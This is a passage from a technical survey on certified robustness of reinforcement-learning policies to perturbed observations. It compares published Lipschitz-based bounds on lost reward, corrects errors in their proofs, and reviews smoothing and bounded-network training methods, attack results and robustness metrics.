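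They also interpret the improved formula in terms of discounting. We can think of a discount factor of 0.99 as a 1 per cent chance at each step that the process ends. In the machine example, the perturbation adds another 1 per cent chance, so the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. The expected number of steps before the process ends falls from 100 to about 50, and half the value is lost.

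The linear form remains common. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) bounds the error in a policy's value by R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest TV error in the simulator's next-state distribution. The paper uses this bound to motivate a training objective, where a constant factor matters little, but in a certificate the same factor can determine whether there is any guarantee.

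### The published bounds side by side

The published bounds make different assumptions about rewards. Zhang et al. and Bukharin et al. use the largest absolute reward, so their formulas cover rewards from −1 to 1 even when the actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. We can correct for this by subtracting ½ from every reward. This lowers both V and V′ by 50, leaving the gap between them unchanged, but halves the largest absolute reward.

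The table uses the example values. Bukharin and colleagues measure changes in the policy by L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, so their constant is 4 for a policy with L = 2.

| Bound | Formula | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −½ to ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues, as stated | 2 · (2L) · ε · max\|r\| / (1 − γ)² | 400 | 200 |
| Bukharin and colleagues, from the steps of their proof | (2L) · ε · max\|r\| / (1 − γ)² | 200 | 100 |
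| Zhang and colleagues, as stated | 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · max\|r\| · δ | 198 | 99 (not valid) |
| Wu and colleagues | R_max · δ / (1 − γ)² | 100 | Requires nonnegative rewards |
| Coupling bound | R_max · δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)) | 50.3 | 50.3 |

In the coupling bound, R_max stands for the difference between the largest and smallest reward, so shifting the rewards has no effect.

In their proof, Bukharin and colleagues split the loss into two parts. One comes from visiting different states and is at most γ·(2L)·ε/(1 − γ)². The other comes from choosing different actions in the same states and is at most (2L)·ε/(1 − γ). These two bounds sum to exactly (2L)·ε/(1 − γ)², but the proof rounds each one up to this total, so the bound in the theorem is twice as large. A reader who mistakenly puts the TV constant into the theorem therefore still gets a valid bound.

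The figure of 99 for Zhang and colleagues cannot be right in general. In the machine example with a very small δ, the loss is almost exactly 10,000·δ, but their formula with shifted rewards gives a bound of only 9,901·δ. The discrepancy is clearer with a shorter horizon. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and rewards of ½ while running and −½ otherwise, the loss is 0.364, but their formula gives a bound of 0.3. The error is in the term for the immediate reward. The proof averages this term over the occupancy distribution, whose weights add up to 1, and omits the factor of 1/(1 − γ) that turns the average into a discounted sum over steps. Restoring the factor changes 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² into 1/(1 − γ)², which raises 198 to 200 and 99 to 100.

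The mistake is harmless when rewards are nonnegative, because the formula uses the largest absolute reward, which more than makes up for the error. It also doesn't affect their training method, which relies only on the loss shrinking as the TV change shrinks. After these corrections, all three papers support the same bound, which is the range of the rewards times δ/(1 − γ)².

### When the bounds become empty

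The usual bound reaches the largest possible loss at δ = 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999. About 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so at this δ the perturbation can change an average of one action within that horizon. If one wrong action can lose all the reward, that is enough for the linear estimate to reach the maximum. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound of Zhang and colleagues as stated already reaches the largest possible loss at δ ≈ 0.005, and that of Bukharin and colleagues at 0.0025.

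The coupling bound is about half the maximum at δ = 1 − γ and approaches the maximum only as δ approaches 1. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the coupling bound is 91.7 and the usual bound is 1,000. The two are nearly equal for small deviations. With the same γ and δ = 0.001, the coupling bound is 9.1 and the usual bound is 10.

The sharper bound therefore helps little when a designer needs a strong guarantee. The usual bound guarantees that a policy loses at most 10 per cent of the maximum value when δ ≤ 0.001, and the coupling bound guarantees this when δ ≤ 0.0011. For a policy with L = 2, the coupling bound therefore allows observation errors of up to about 0.00055.

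Typical experiments are far outside this range. In one CartPole experiment, Wu and colleagues aimed for a network constant of 10 and perturbed observations by up to 0.1. If the network meets that target, the softmax formula shows that δ is at most 0.46. With γ = 0.99, the coupling bound on lost reward is then about 99 out of 100, so a policy that never drops the pole is guaranteed to keep only about 1 per cent of its value.

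The usefulness of a bound on the loss also depends on the policy's value without perturbations. If rewards are nonnegative, a policy with a value of 40 cannot lose more than 40, so a bound of 50 adds no information. For a policy with a value of 100, the same bound guarantees a value of about 50 under any permitted perturbation.

### Why the environment need not be smooth

None of these arguments requires similar actions to have similar effects, or similar states to have similar values. The perturbation changes only the observation, so both runs have the same true states and rewards until their actions differ, however abrupt the environment's dynamics are. From then on, the bound uses the largest difference in reward that the range permits.

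The same bound therefore holds where rewards jump, as with the spacecraft landing or the car close to a post. Wu and colleagues state their theorem for smooth environments, but only their certificate for deterministic policies uses the smoothness assumption.

The price of this generality is that the policy itself must be smooth in TV, which rules out almost all deterministic policies.

### Mistakes that can be undone

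A policy can recover from most mistakes. A car that drifts slightly out of its lane can steer back, and a cart pushed the wrong way once can usually rebalance its pole at the next step. The coupling bound doesn't account for recovery, because it is calculated as if the two runs never earned the same reward again after they first differ.

If we know how much a single wrong action can cost, we can do better. Let C be the largest difference in value between two actions at the same state, assuming true observations afterwards. The performance difference lemma, in the version that uses these action values, gives

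V − V′ ≤ C·δ/(1 − γ).

If a mistake can lose all future reward, C is R_max/(1 − γ) and the bound is the usual one. If a mistake can lose at most one step's reward, C is R_max and the bound in the example is 1.

To see how much recovery matters, suppose the stopped machine restarts with some probability at each step. Everything else is as before, with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Since δ = 1 − γ, the bound C·δ/(1 − γ) equals C.

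| Probability of restarting at each step | Average steps stopped | Actual loss | C·δ/(1 − γ) | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No restart | 50.3 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 33.9 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50.3 |

The loss ranges from 2 to 50 across the rows, even though the policy, its Lipschitz constant and the perturbation are the same in all of them. The coupling bound is exact when the machine never restarts, but 25 times too large when it restarts after one step. The bound based on C is loose for permanent failures but nearly exact for brief ones, so a designer who knows C can use the smaller of the two bounds.

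C depends on how soon the consequences of a mistake disappear. Suppose one run takes a wrong action, another takes the right one, and both act on true observations afterwards. If we can couple them so that they are in the same state again after m steps on average, counting the step of the mistake, then C is at most m·R_max. For the machine that restarts with probability 0.1, m is 11 and C is 10.1.

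*MINT* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses such meeting times when an agent learns about one policy from data that another policy collected. The method follows a coupled run of each policy and stops looking further ahead once the two runs meet. Constructing that coupling requires the environment's transition probabilities, so the practical algorithm instead uses a test based only on the action probabilities. The paper also notes that the mixing time, which measures how many steps a process takes before its state barely depends on where it started, is hard to estimate from data. C is also hard to estimate in a complicated environment. An estimate from a learned value function may be informative, but it does not give a certificate without a proof that it is large enough.

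Even the first disagreement may be harmless, because two different actions can lead to the same next state. For example, a robot already against a wall stays where it is if both actions push it into the wall. Han and colleagues prove that the TV distance between the next-state distributions is at most the TV distance between the action distributions, and it can be much smaller. The coupling bound uses the distance between action distributions because that is the only distance the Lipschitz constant bounds.

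When the environment is small and fully known, the worst-case loss can be calculated exactly. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, finding the best adversary is an ordinary decision problem in which the adversary's actions are the observations it may present and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Their algorithm starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly recalculates each value under the most damaging permitted observation. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. For the restarting machine, this calculation would find the losses in the table. The calculation needs the transition probabilities and rewards of every state, while the Lipschitz bound needs only L, ε, γ and the range of the rewards.

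## Building policies with a small constant, and the cost

The bounds on lost reward are useful only when L·ε is far below 1, and ordinary training does nothing to keep L small. A designer can penalise large changes in the action distribution during training, build the network from layers that stretch distances by at most a set factor, or average the policy over random noise in its observations. Only the last two can give a provable upper bound on L, but penalties and related training methods have produced some of the best results against simulated attacks.

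### A penalty on the worst nearby change

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training stochastic policies, and call the result SA-PPO. Their policies are Gaussian, with a mean μ(o) and a covariance matrix C that does not depend on the observation. The penalty is

½ · (sum over training observations o) max over o′ in B(o) of (μ(o′) − μ(o))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(o′) − μ(o)).

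Each term, including the ½, is the largest KL divergence that a permitted perturbation can cause at o. If a perturbation can shift the mean by up to half a standard deviation, the term is 0.125.

Gradient ascent cannot find the worst o′ if it starts at o′ = o, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the ascent steps (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD) or use convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on the maximum divergence and train the network to lower that bound.

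The constant can be large even when the penalty is small, because the penalty is a sum over observations and L is a maximum. If perturbations can shift the mean by 0.3 standard deviations at every observation in a batch of 100, the penalty is 4.5 and the largest TV change is 0.12. If they can shift it by 3 standard deviations at one observation and not at all at the others, the penalty is still 4.5, but the largest TV change is 0.87. The penalty also does not cover observations that never came up in training. After training, convex relaxation can give a proven limit on the change at any single observation, but checking observations one at a time does not give a global constant.

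Bukharin and colleagues use a similar penalty for teams of agents and found that it can make training unstable. They address this by computing the perturbation with a fixed number of gradient steps and differentiating through those steps as well, so that each policy update accounts for how the worst perturbation will change in response.

### Layers that limit stretching

Wu and colleagues rescale every weight matrix W in the network to

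Ŵ = W · softplus(c)/‖W‖∞, where softplus(c) = ln(1 + eᶜ).

The max-norm constant of the layer is then exactly softplus(c), and training adjusts c along with the weights. An extra term in the training loss,

λ · max(softplus(c₁) · … · softplus(c_M) − K₀, 0),

pushes the product over the M layers down to a target K₀ and has no effect below it. Since this is itself a penalty, the product can end up above the target. A certificate should therefore use the product after training, which is easy to calculate. For a softmax policy, half that product is an upper bound on L in the ℓ∞ norm.

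Barbara and colleagues compare layers that guarantee a chosen bound throughout training. Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value. A Cayley layer starts from an unrestricted square matrix P, forms A = P − Pᵀ and uses the weights (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which preserve all lengths. A Sandwich layer combines two matrices A and B with an activation function s:

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ s(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

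Here Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. With a single hidden unit, A and B are numbers with A² + B² = 1, and the absolute value of the layer's slope is at most 2|AB| ≤ 1. The individual weight matrices may have norms above 1, so a Sandwich layer can represent more functions than a Cayley layer. Multiplying the network's input and output each by √K₀ sets the guaranteed bound to K₀. For a softmax policy at temperature 1, this gives L ≤ 0.354·K₀ in the Euclidean norm.

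SortRL, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each unit adds its own biases to the outputs of the previous layer, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. The first three steps never increase the largest difference between corresponding coordinates of two inputs, and the weighted sum doesn't either because its weights total at most 1. Training changes only the biases.

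SortRL then chooses the action with the highest score. Its TV constant is therefore infinite, but a perturbation smaller than half the gap between the top two scores cannot change the action. At ε = 5/255, a gap of about 0.04 is enough to keep the action the same. If the policy instead applied softmax with temperature T to the same scores, its constant would be at most 1/(2T).

### Averaging over observation noise

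Gaussian smoothing works on any policy, however abrupt. It replaces π with

π̄(·|o) = E[π(·|o + η)],

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each reading. The smoothed policy satisfies

L ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ

in the Euclidean norm, whatever π is.

To prove this, take any event A, such as "push left". The probability π̄(A|o) is the average of π(A|x) over a Gaussian distribution of x centred on o, and π̄(A|o′) is the same average with the Gaussian centred on o′. Since π(A|x) lies between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most the TV distance between the Gaussians. The exact formula for Gaussian policies gives this TV distance as 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where d is the distance from o to o′, and this is at most d/(σ√(2π)). The same bound holds for every event, so it also bounds the TV distance between π̄(·|o) and π̄(·|o′).

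No smaller constant works for every policy. The greedy rule "push left if o is positive" has an infinite constant. After smoothing, it pushes left with probability Φ(o/σ), whose slope at o = 0 is exactly 1/(σ√(2π)).

Running a smoothed policy takes no extra computation. The agent adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on the result, so its action has exactly the distribution π̄. The guarantee fails if the adversary can see the noise before choosing the perturbation. Adding noise to the action instead gives a constant that still depends on the network constant K.

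The agent must act on noisy observations even when no one is attacking. With n readings, the ℓ∞ constant can be √n times the Euclidean one, so guaranteeing L ≤ 5 in the ℓ∞ norm for CartPole's four readings requires σ = 0.16. CartPole ends a run when the pole leans more than about 0.21 radians, so noise of this size hides most of the information in the angle reading. For an 84 by 84 image, the factor √n is 84. Training on noisy observations can help the policy perform better under this noise. Wu and colleagues describe a method by Kumar, Levine and Feizi that trains in this way and provides a proven lower bound on the smoothed policy's average total reward under ℓ2-bounded perturbations.

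| Method | What it proves | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, searching for the worst perturbation | Nothing | None |
| Penalty, with convex relaxation | A limit on the change at each observation checked | None |
| Weight normalisation, softmax policy | K is at most the product of the layer norms | Half the product (ℓ∞) |
| Spectral, Cayley or Sandwich layers, softmax policy | K ≤ K₀ | 0.354·K₀ (ℓ2) |
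| SortRL, greedy policy | K ≤ 1, and a radius within which the action stays the same | None, since L is infinite |
| Gaussian smoothing | The TV bound itself | 0.4/σ (ℓ2) |

### Results with penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on three simulated robots, with perturbations of up to 0.05 or 0.075 in each normalised reading. They ran five attacks on every policy, averaged the reward over 50 episodes for each attack, and reported the lowest average. One of the strongest attacks, Robust Sarsa, learns how much reward each action leads to and picks the perturbation that pushes the policy towards a low-reward action. The SA-PPO figures below are for the SGLD version.

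| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, strongest attack | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 733 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The Humanoid policy kept 92 per cent of its reward under attack, but the Hopper policy kept only 40 per cent. The penalty did not lower the reward without attacks on any of the three robots. Because training runs vary a lot, Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment at least 15 times, and most SA-PPO policies did better under attack than the PPO policies. Simply attacking the policy during training worked very badly. With attacks on half the training steps, the Humanoid policy earned a reward of 234 even without perturbed observations.

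Later attacks reduced these gains. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained 17 policies per method and tested the median one with six attacks, two of which train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Under the strongest attack, SA-PPO's reward on Walker2d was 997.

Their own method, BAR-PPO, instead uses the same KL divergence to look for the perturbation that changes the action distribution most. It then trains the policy to earn reward under that perturbation, alongside the usual training on true observations. The table gives the reward without an attack, then the reward under the strongest attack.

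| Robot and ε | PPO | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant (four legs), 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BAR-PPO has the highest reward under attack on all four robots, though its lead on Hopper is negligible. It provides no certified guarantee of robustness. Stronger attacks lowered the SA-PPO results, which is a reason to expect that they would lower these figures too.

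### Results with bounded networks

Wu and colleagues trained policies to copy an expert from 100 recorded runs, with and without weight normalisation, and averaged the results over 300 test episodes. The second column gives the target for the network constant.

| Task and ε | Target K₀ | No attack, ordinary | No attack, bounded | Worst case, ordinary | Worst case, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
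| Hopper, 0.03 | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2d, 0.03 | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid, 0.03 | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole, 0.10 | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The robot policies are deterministic, so the first three rows provide no evidence about L. Only CartPole used a stochastic policy, and its worst-case score, which came from the Robust Sarsa attack, improved by just 21 points out of a possible 500. Against an attacker trained to change the policy's output as much as possible, the bounded CartPole policy scored 301 and the ordinary one 195. A small constant directly limits how much that attacker can change the output, whereas Robust Sarsa can search for small changes that greatly reduce reward.

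The comparison method, a penalty like the one Shen and colleagues introduced, scored 177 on CartPole in the worst case and 440 without an attack, so it did worse on that task than no protection. Wu and colleagues also varied the target. A high target left the policy about as fragile as an ordinary one, and a very low target reduced its reward even on true observations.

SortRL has the strongest results on video games. A SortRL network learns by copying an ordinary policy on 100,000 recorded screens, and a second term in the loss widens the chosen action's lead over the others. In the Atari chase game RoadRunner, when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 5/255, SortRL scored 40,905, the best earlier method scored 31,545, and an ordinary policy scored 0. Without an attack, SortRL scored 43,697 and the ordinary policy it had copied scored 43,390. However, Nie and colleagues found small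 drops in score without attacks on two simpler tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander.

Those attacks follow the network's gradient, which may not work well against a network full of sorting steps. The certified results do not depend on the attack. At ε = 1/255, 99.7 to 100 per cent of SortRL's actions in the four Atari games came with a proof that no permitted perturbation could change them. For Zhang and colleagues' method in the same comparison, the figure ranged from 60 per cent on RoadRunner to 100 per cent on two of the games.

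Barbara and colleagues trained Pong policies with different layers and measured the smallest ℓ2 attack that made each policy lose.

| Layers | Guaranteed bound on K | Score without attack | Smallest winning ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | Loses anyway |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 154 |
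| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | Above 200 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 20.2 | 99 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 43 |

A Sandwich network with a bound of 10 lost less than a point and withstood attacks ten times larger. A spectrally normalised network with the same bound lost almost every rally. Smoothness alone does not explain this poor result. A Sandwich network whose constant could not exceed 20 scored 20.2, while a spectrally normalised network with a bound of 60 scored only 1.2, although its actual constant was at least 24.7. The spectrally normalised layers themselves slowed learning or kept the network from reaching good policies, so part of the performance loss attributed to a small constant comes from the crude method used to enforce it.

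The measured robustness also far exceeds what the bound guarantees. For a softmax policy, K ≤ 10 gives L ≤ 3.54. The attack sizes are evidently on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Even if the bound refers to pixels rescaled to between 0 and 1, an attack of size 200 gives L·ε = 2.8, which is more than the maximum possible total variation distance, so the bound doesn't limit how much the policy can change.

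### A limit set by the task

Some tasks need a large constant. Suppose two observations 0.05 apart call for different actions, and the policy must choose the right one at least 95 per cent of the time. The probability of "left" is then at least 0.95 at one observation and at most 0.05 at the other, so the TV distance is at least 0.9 and

L ≥ 0.9/0.05 = 18.

In general, a policy with accuracy p at each of two observations that are a distance d apart and require different actions must have L ≥ (2p − 1)/d, however it is trained. For Gaussian smoothing, this limits σ to at most about 0.015.

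With L = 18 and γ = 0.99, the coupling bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 per cent of the maximum value only for errors up to about 0.00006, or about 1/800 of the gap between the two observations. This range is so small partly because the bound is loose, but the task also limits how robust a policy can be. An adversary with ε = 0.025 can show the policy the same midpoint in both situations, so a policy that acts only on the current reading can be right at most half the time on average.

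Barbara and colleagues found a similar limit in a pendulum swing-up task, where the best policy reverses the motor abruptly. An unrestricted network scored −153, and a Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored −157. The Sandwich network also worked with a delay of 0.1 seconds, but the unrestricted one failed. Performance got worse when the bound was lowered to 3.

### Near-optimal smooth policies

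If the environment is smooth, a policy can avoid abrupt switches at a limited cost, because two actions are nearly equally good wherever the better one changes. Bukharin and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let L_r and L_P be the most that the reward and the next-state distribution (in L1) can change per unit of change in the state. The value of each action then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

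L_Q = L_r + γL_P/(1 − γ).

By the theorem, for m actions and any h > 0, there is a policy whose value is within 2h/(1 − γ) of the optimum and whose L1 constant is at most m·ln(m)·L_Q/h.

The published proof contains a mistake. It applies softmax to the optimal action values with temperature T = h/ln m and asserts that actions worse than the best by h or more have a total probability of at most h. With two actions whose values differ by exactly h, the worse one has probability 1/3, however small h is. The theorem is still true, and a simpler argument gives a better bound. The expected action value under softmax is below the maximum by at most T·ln m, so the performance difference lemma limits the total loss to T·ln(m)/(1 − γ). The sharp softmax factor gives L ≤ L_Q/(2T). If D is the loss we are willing to accept, choosing T to match it gives

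L ≤ L_Q·ln(m)/(2(1 − γ)·D).

With two actions, γ = 0.99, L_r = 1 and L_P = 0.01, L_Q is 1.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we accept a loss of 10 out of a possible 100, the improved bound guarantees a policy with L ≤ 6.9. The theorem as published gives a TV constant of 27.6 for the same loss. If we accept a loss of only 1, the improved bound rises to 69.

This does not contradict the limit of 18. In such an environment, each action's value changes by at most 0.1 between two observations 0.05 apart. If the best action differs between them, taking one observation's best action at the other lowers the value by at most 0.2, so the policy gains little by choosing the best action 95 per cent of the time.

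We can now add what a policy gives up for smoothness to what it loses from perturbations. In the example, a policy that gives up D has L ≤ 69/D, and the usual bound limits its further loss to 10,000·L·ε, which is at most 69/D when ε = 0.0001. The total, D + 69/D, is smallest at D = 8.3, where it is 16.6. Without further information, this is the best guarantee the method can give, and it grows with the square root of ε. Wu and colleagues describe a similar sum, of copying error and certified loss, for policies that copy an expert.

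The theorem proves that a smooth policy exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Bukharin and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide network can approximate a smooth policy without becoming much steeper. In their experiments, networks with 128 or 256 hidden units held up better in strongly altered environments than networks with 32 or 64.

### Capping the loss of reward

The weight on a penalty does not tell a designer how much reward it will cost. Jarne Ornia and colleagues let the designer fix that amount in advance. Their lexicographic method first maximises reward, then makes the policy as insensitive to noise as it can without letting the reward fall by more than a set tolerance. During training, a multiplier puts more weight on reward whenever the policy breaks this limit. The sensitivity term is

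½ · (average over states x) of the sum over actions a of (π(a|x) − π̄(a|x))²,

where π̄ is the policy averaged over artificial noise. Minimising this term alone would produce a policy that ignores its observations and has L = 0, so the reward limit is what keeps the policy useful. If the underlying training algorithm converges, the method converges to a policy within the tolerance of the reward that the algorithm would have reached. That may be only a local optimum.

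They trained ten agents per method on small grid worlds and reported the median agent. The tolerance was apparently meant to keep 99 per cent of the reward. In a world where the agent must cross lava, PPO earned 0.95 without noise and 0.50 with uniform noise. The lexicographic version earned 0.93 and 0.92, and SA-PPO earned 0.88 and 0.64. Against an adversary, SA-PPO earned 0.82, the lexicographic policy 0.50 and PPO 0. Each of the two robust methods therefore did best under the kind of noise it was trained for, which was average noise for the lexicographic version and the worst case for SA-PPO. Neither method certifies a Lipschitz constant for the policy.

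### Do optimality and robustness conflict?

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy can be robust without losing reward. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues had suggested otherwise, by showing that a single policy may not be best from every state under attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues restrict the adversary to perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. The ordinary optimal policy then takes an optimal action whatever the adversary shows it, so it is also the optimal robust policy. They argue that the restriction affects almost none of the state space in complex tasks.

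A system can spend much of its time in a small part of the state space. A well-balanced pole stays near o = 0 for most of a run, and a small observation error there reverses the best push. The restriction removes the attacks that matter most in that region.

The later paper by Li, Lv and colleagues, which shares several authors with the first, accepts the theorem but finds that reward on true observations and worst-case reward conflict in practice. Training against the strongest adversary reduced reward on true observations by 32 per cent on Hopper, 56 per cent on Walker2d, 68 per cent on Ant and 72 per cent on HalfCheetah. It raised worst-case reward on all four, for example from −3,107 to 1,648 on Ant.

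They attribute the low reward to the search for a policy. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the training objective for fragile policies, which often lie between one robust policy and a better one. Gradient ascent cannot get past these fragile policies, so it stops at a robust policy with low reward. In an example with two states, this happened for about a third of starting policies.

Results with the KL-based adversary support this explanation. Even without the extra training on true observations, policies trained against it earned 75 to 156 per cent more reward without attacks than policies trained against the strongest adversary, and their worst-case reward was also higher. Much of the lost reward was therefore avoidable. But full BAR-PPO still earns 4 per cent less than PPO on HalfCheetah and 7 per cent less on Ant without attacks, and the strongest attack removes 34 to 64 per cent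 of its reward across the four robots. Under the theorem, there should be no loss at all, so either training is still far from the optimal policy or the attacks do change which action is best.

For the Lipschitz constant, the conflict is harder to avoid, because a small L is a stricter requirement than robustness. Suppose the true observation is always at least 0.1 from zero, the best push depends only on its sign, and ε = 0.05. The greedy policy always chooses the best push, even under attack, so it is both optimal and perfectly robust. Yet its constant is infinite over the whole interval, and 10 over the readings that can occur. Even the constant of 10 only bounds the per-step deviation by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, although the true deviation is 0. Training this policy to have a smaller constant would make it choose the wrong push some of the time without making it more robust.

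## How the constant differs from adversarial-robustness metrics

A policy's Lipschitz constant L limits how much its action probabilities can change when its observations are perturbed. Most robustness tests instead measure how much damage a perturbation does, usually by attacking a trained policy and reporting the reward it still earns. The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders, because a small change in the action may reduce reward far more than a large one.

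### Five common metrics

The return under a named attack is the average total reward a policy earns while a particular algorithm perturbs its observations by at most ε. A stronger attack may exist, so apart from sampling error this return is an upper bound on the worst-case return. It depends on both the policy's skill and its robustness, so a policy that earns 1,000 with or without the attack ranks below one that falls from 5,000 to 1,500.

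The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves a stated goal. The goal may be to change the action at one step or to make the policy lose a game, and rates for different goals are not comparable. In tests by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, an ordinary network lost all 50 games of Pong by the maximum score when each pixel could change by 1/255, which is a success rate of 100 per cent if the goal is to make the network lose. For a stochastic policy, a changed action does not show that an attack worked, because the policy can choose different actions for the same observation.

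The action certification rate is the share of actions during a run that are proven not to change under any perturbation of size at most ε. It suits policies that choose greedily among a few actions. The lack of a proof does not mean that an attack exists. One of Zhang and colleagues' Pong networks had a certification rate of 0 and still kept its perfect score of 21 under attack. In RoadRunner, a network with a rate of 47.5 per cent scored 44,638 without an attack and 44,678 with one.

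A rate of 100 per cent is much more informative than a lower one, because if no action in a run can change, neither can the run or its return. Below 100 per cent, a single changed action may lead to states where few actions are proven to stay the same.

The certified return is a proven lower bound on the expected return under every perturbation of size at most ε. Subtracting the coupling bound from the return with true observations gives such a lower bound. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks, but Chen and colleagues cite several later methods that provide one for smoothed policies.

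The last metric is a policy's tolerance, the largest perturbation size ε at which its worst-case loss stays within a limit the tester sets. An attack that causes loss above the limit at some ε shows that the tolerance is smaller than ε, and a certificate that the loss stays within the limit at ε shows that the tolerance is at least ε.

| Quantity | Needs an attack? | Needs a fixed ε? | Needs the reward? | Needs the environment? | Relation to the true value |
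|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Lipschitz constant L | No | No | No | Only the set of possible observations | Above it if proved from the network, below it if found by search |
| Return under a named attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | At or above the worst-case return |
| Attack success rate | Yes | Yes | Only if the goal involves reward | Yes | At or below the highest possible rate |
| Action certification rate | No | Yes | No | Yes, to produce the runs | At or below the true share of unchangeable actions |
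| Certified return | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, to measure the return without an attack | At or below the worst-case return |
| Largest tolerated perturbation | Only if estimated by attack | No, ε is the result | Yes | Yes | Above it if estimated by attack, below it if certified |

### Disagreement in both directions

The machine that attains the coupling bound also shows how far L and lost reward can diverge. While it runs, its true observation is 0, the right action earns a reward of 1, and the wrong action stops it permanently. The table compares four policies with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005. The last row uses a different machine, in which both actions earn the reward and keep it running.

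| Policy | L | Value with true observations | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the wrong action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the wrong action with probability 2\|o\| | 2 | 100 | 49.7 |
| Takes the wrong action only if the reading exceeds 1 | Infinite | 100 | 100 |
| Switches actions at o = 0, but both actions are right | Infinite | 100 | 100 |

The policy with the smallest constant is the worst of the four, while the two with infinite constants lose nothing. One is steep only at a reading of 1, which a perturbation of 0.005 cannot produce. The other is steep where the machine operates, but its two actions are equally good.

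A policy that ignores its observations also scores perfectly on most of the other metrics. No attack can change its actions, all of them are certifiable, and it tolerates perturbations of any size. Only the return reveals the problem, and the return can depend on the starting state. In the three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, a policy that always takes the same action gets a return of 100 from two of the starting states and 0 from the third. Reports of L should therefore always include the return measured without an attack.

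An attack that swaps two actions is harmless only if the actions are equally good at every state where it can swap them. Suppose a robot stands midway between two identical charging stations. Going left is as good as going right, so one wrong reading does no harm. But after one step to the left, going right wastes time. If the attack can still reverse the robot's choice there, it can keep the robot moving back and forth until its battery is empty.

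Some weaknesses also have little to do with smoothness. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the best policy for a small grid world exactly, without a neural network. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one square made the agent repeatedly walk into a trap. If distance is the number of squares between two positions, every deterministic policy that takes more than one action across this grid has L = 1, whether or not there are traps nearby, so the constant can't separate fragile policies from safe ones here.

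A policy with a memory of past observations earned an almost perfect reward against the same adversary. L does not describe such a policy because it compares responses to single observations, but the policy's return under attack can still be measured. In the 2021 paper, a stronger penalty on action changes also did not make up for these weaknesses. On Hopper, the largest penalty reduced the return without an attack to 1,436, and no penalty setting did as well under attack as policies trained against a learned adversary.

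### Attacks on actions and attacks on reward

At a true state s, presenting the observation ŝ instead changes the expected value of the next action by

Σₐ (π(a|s) − π(a|ŝ)) · Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. An attack can try to make the difference in probabilities large, or it can try to make the whole sum large.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the maximal action difference (MAD) attack in 2020. It searches for the perturbed observation ŝ that maximises the KL divergence between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), without using the reward. For Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance, the same observation maximises the TV distance, so MAD searches for the largest per-step deviation at s, which gives information about the local constant.

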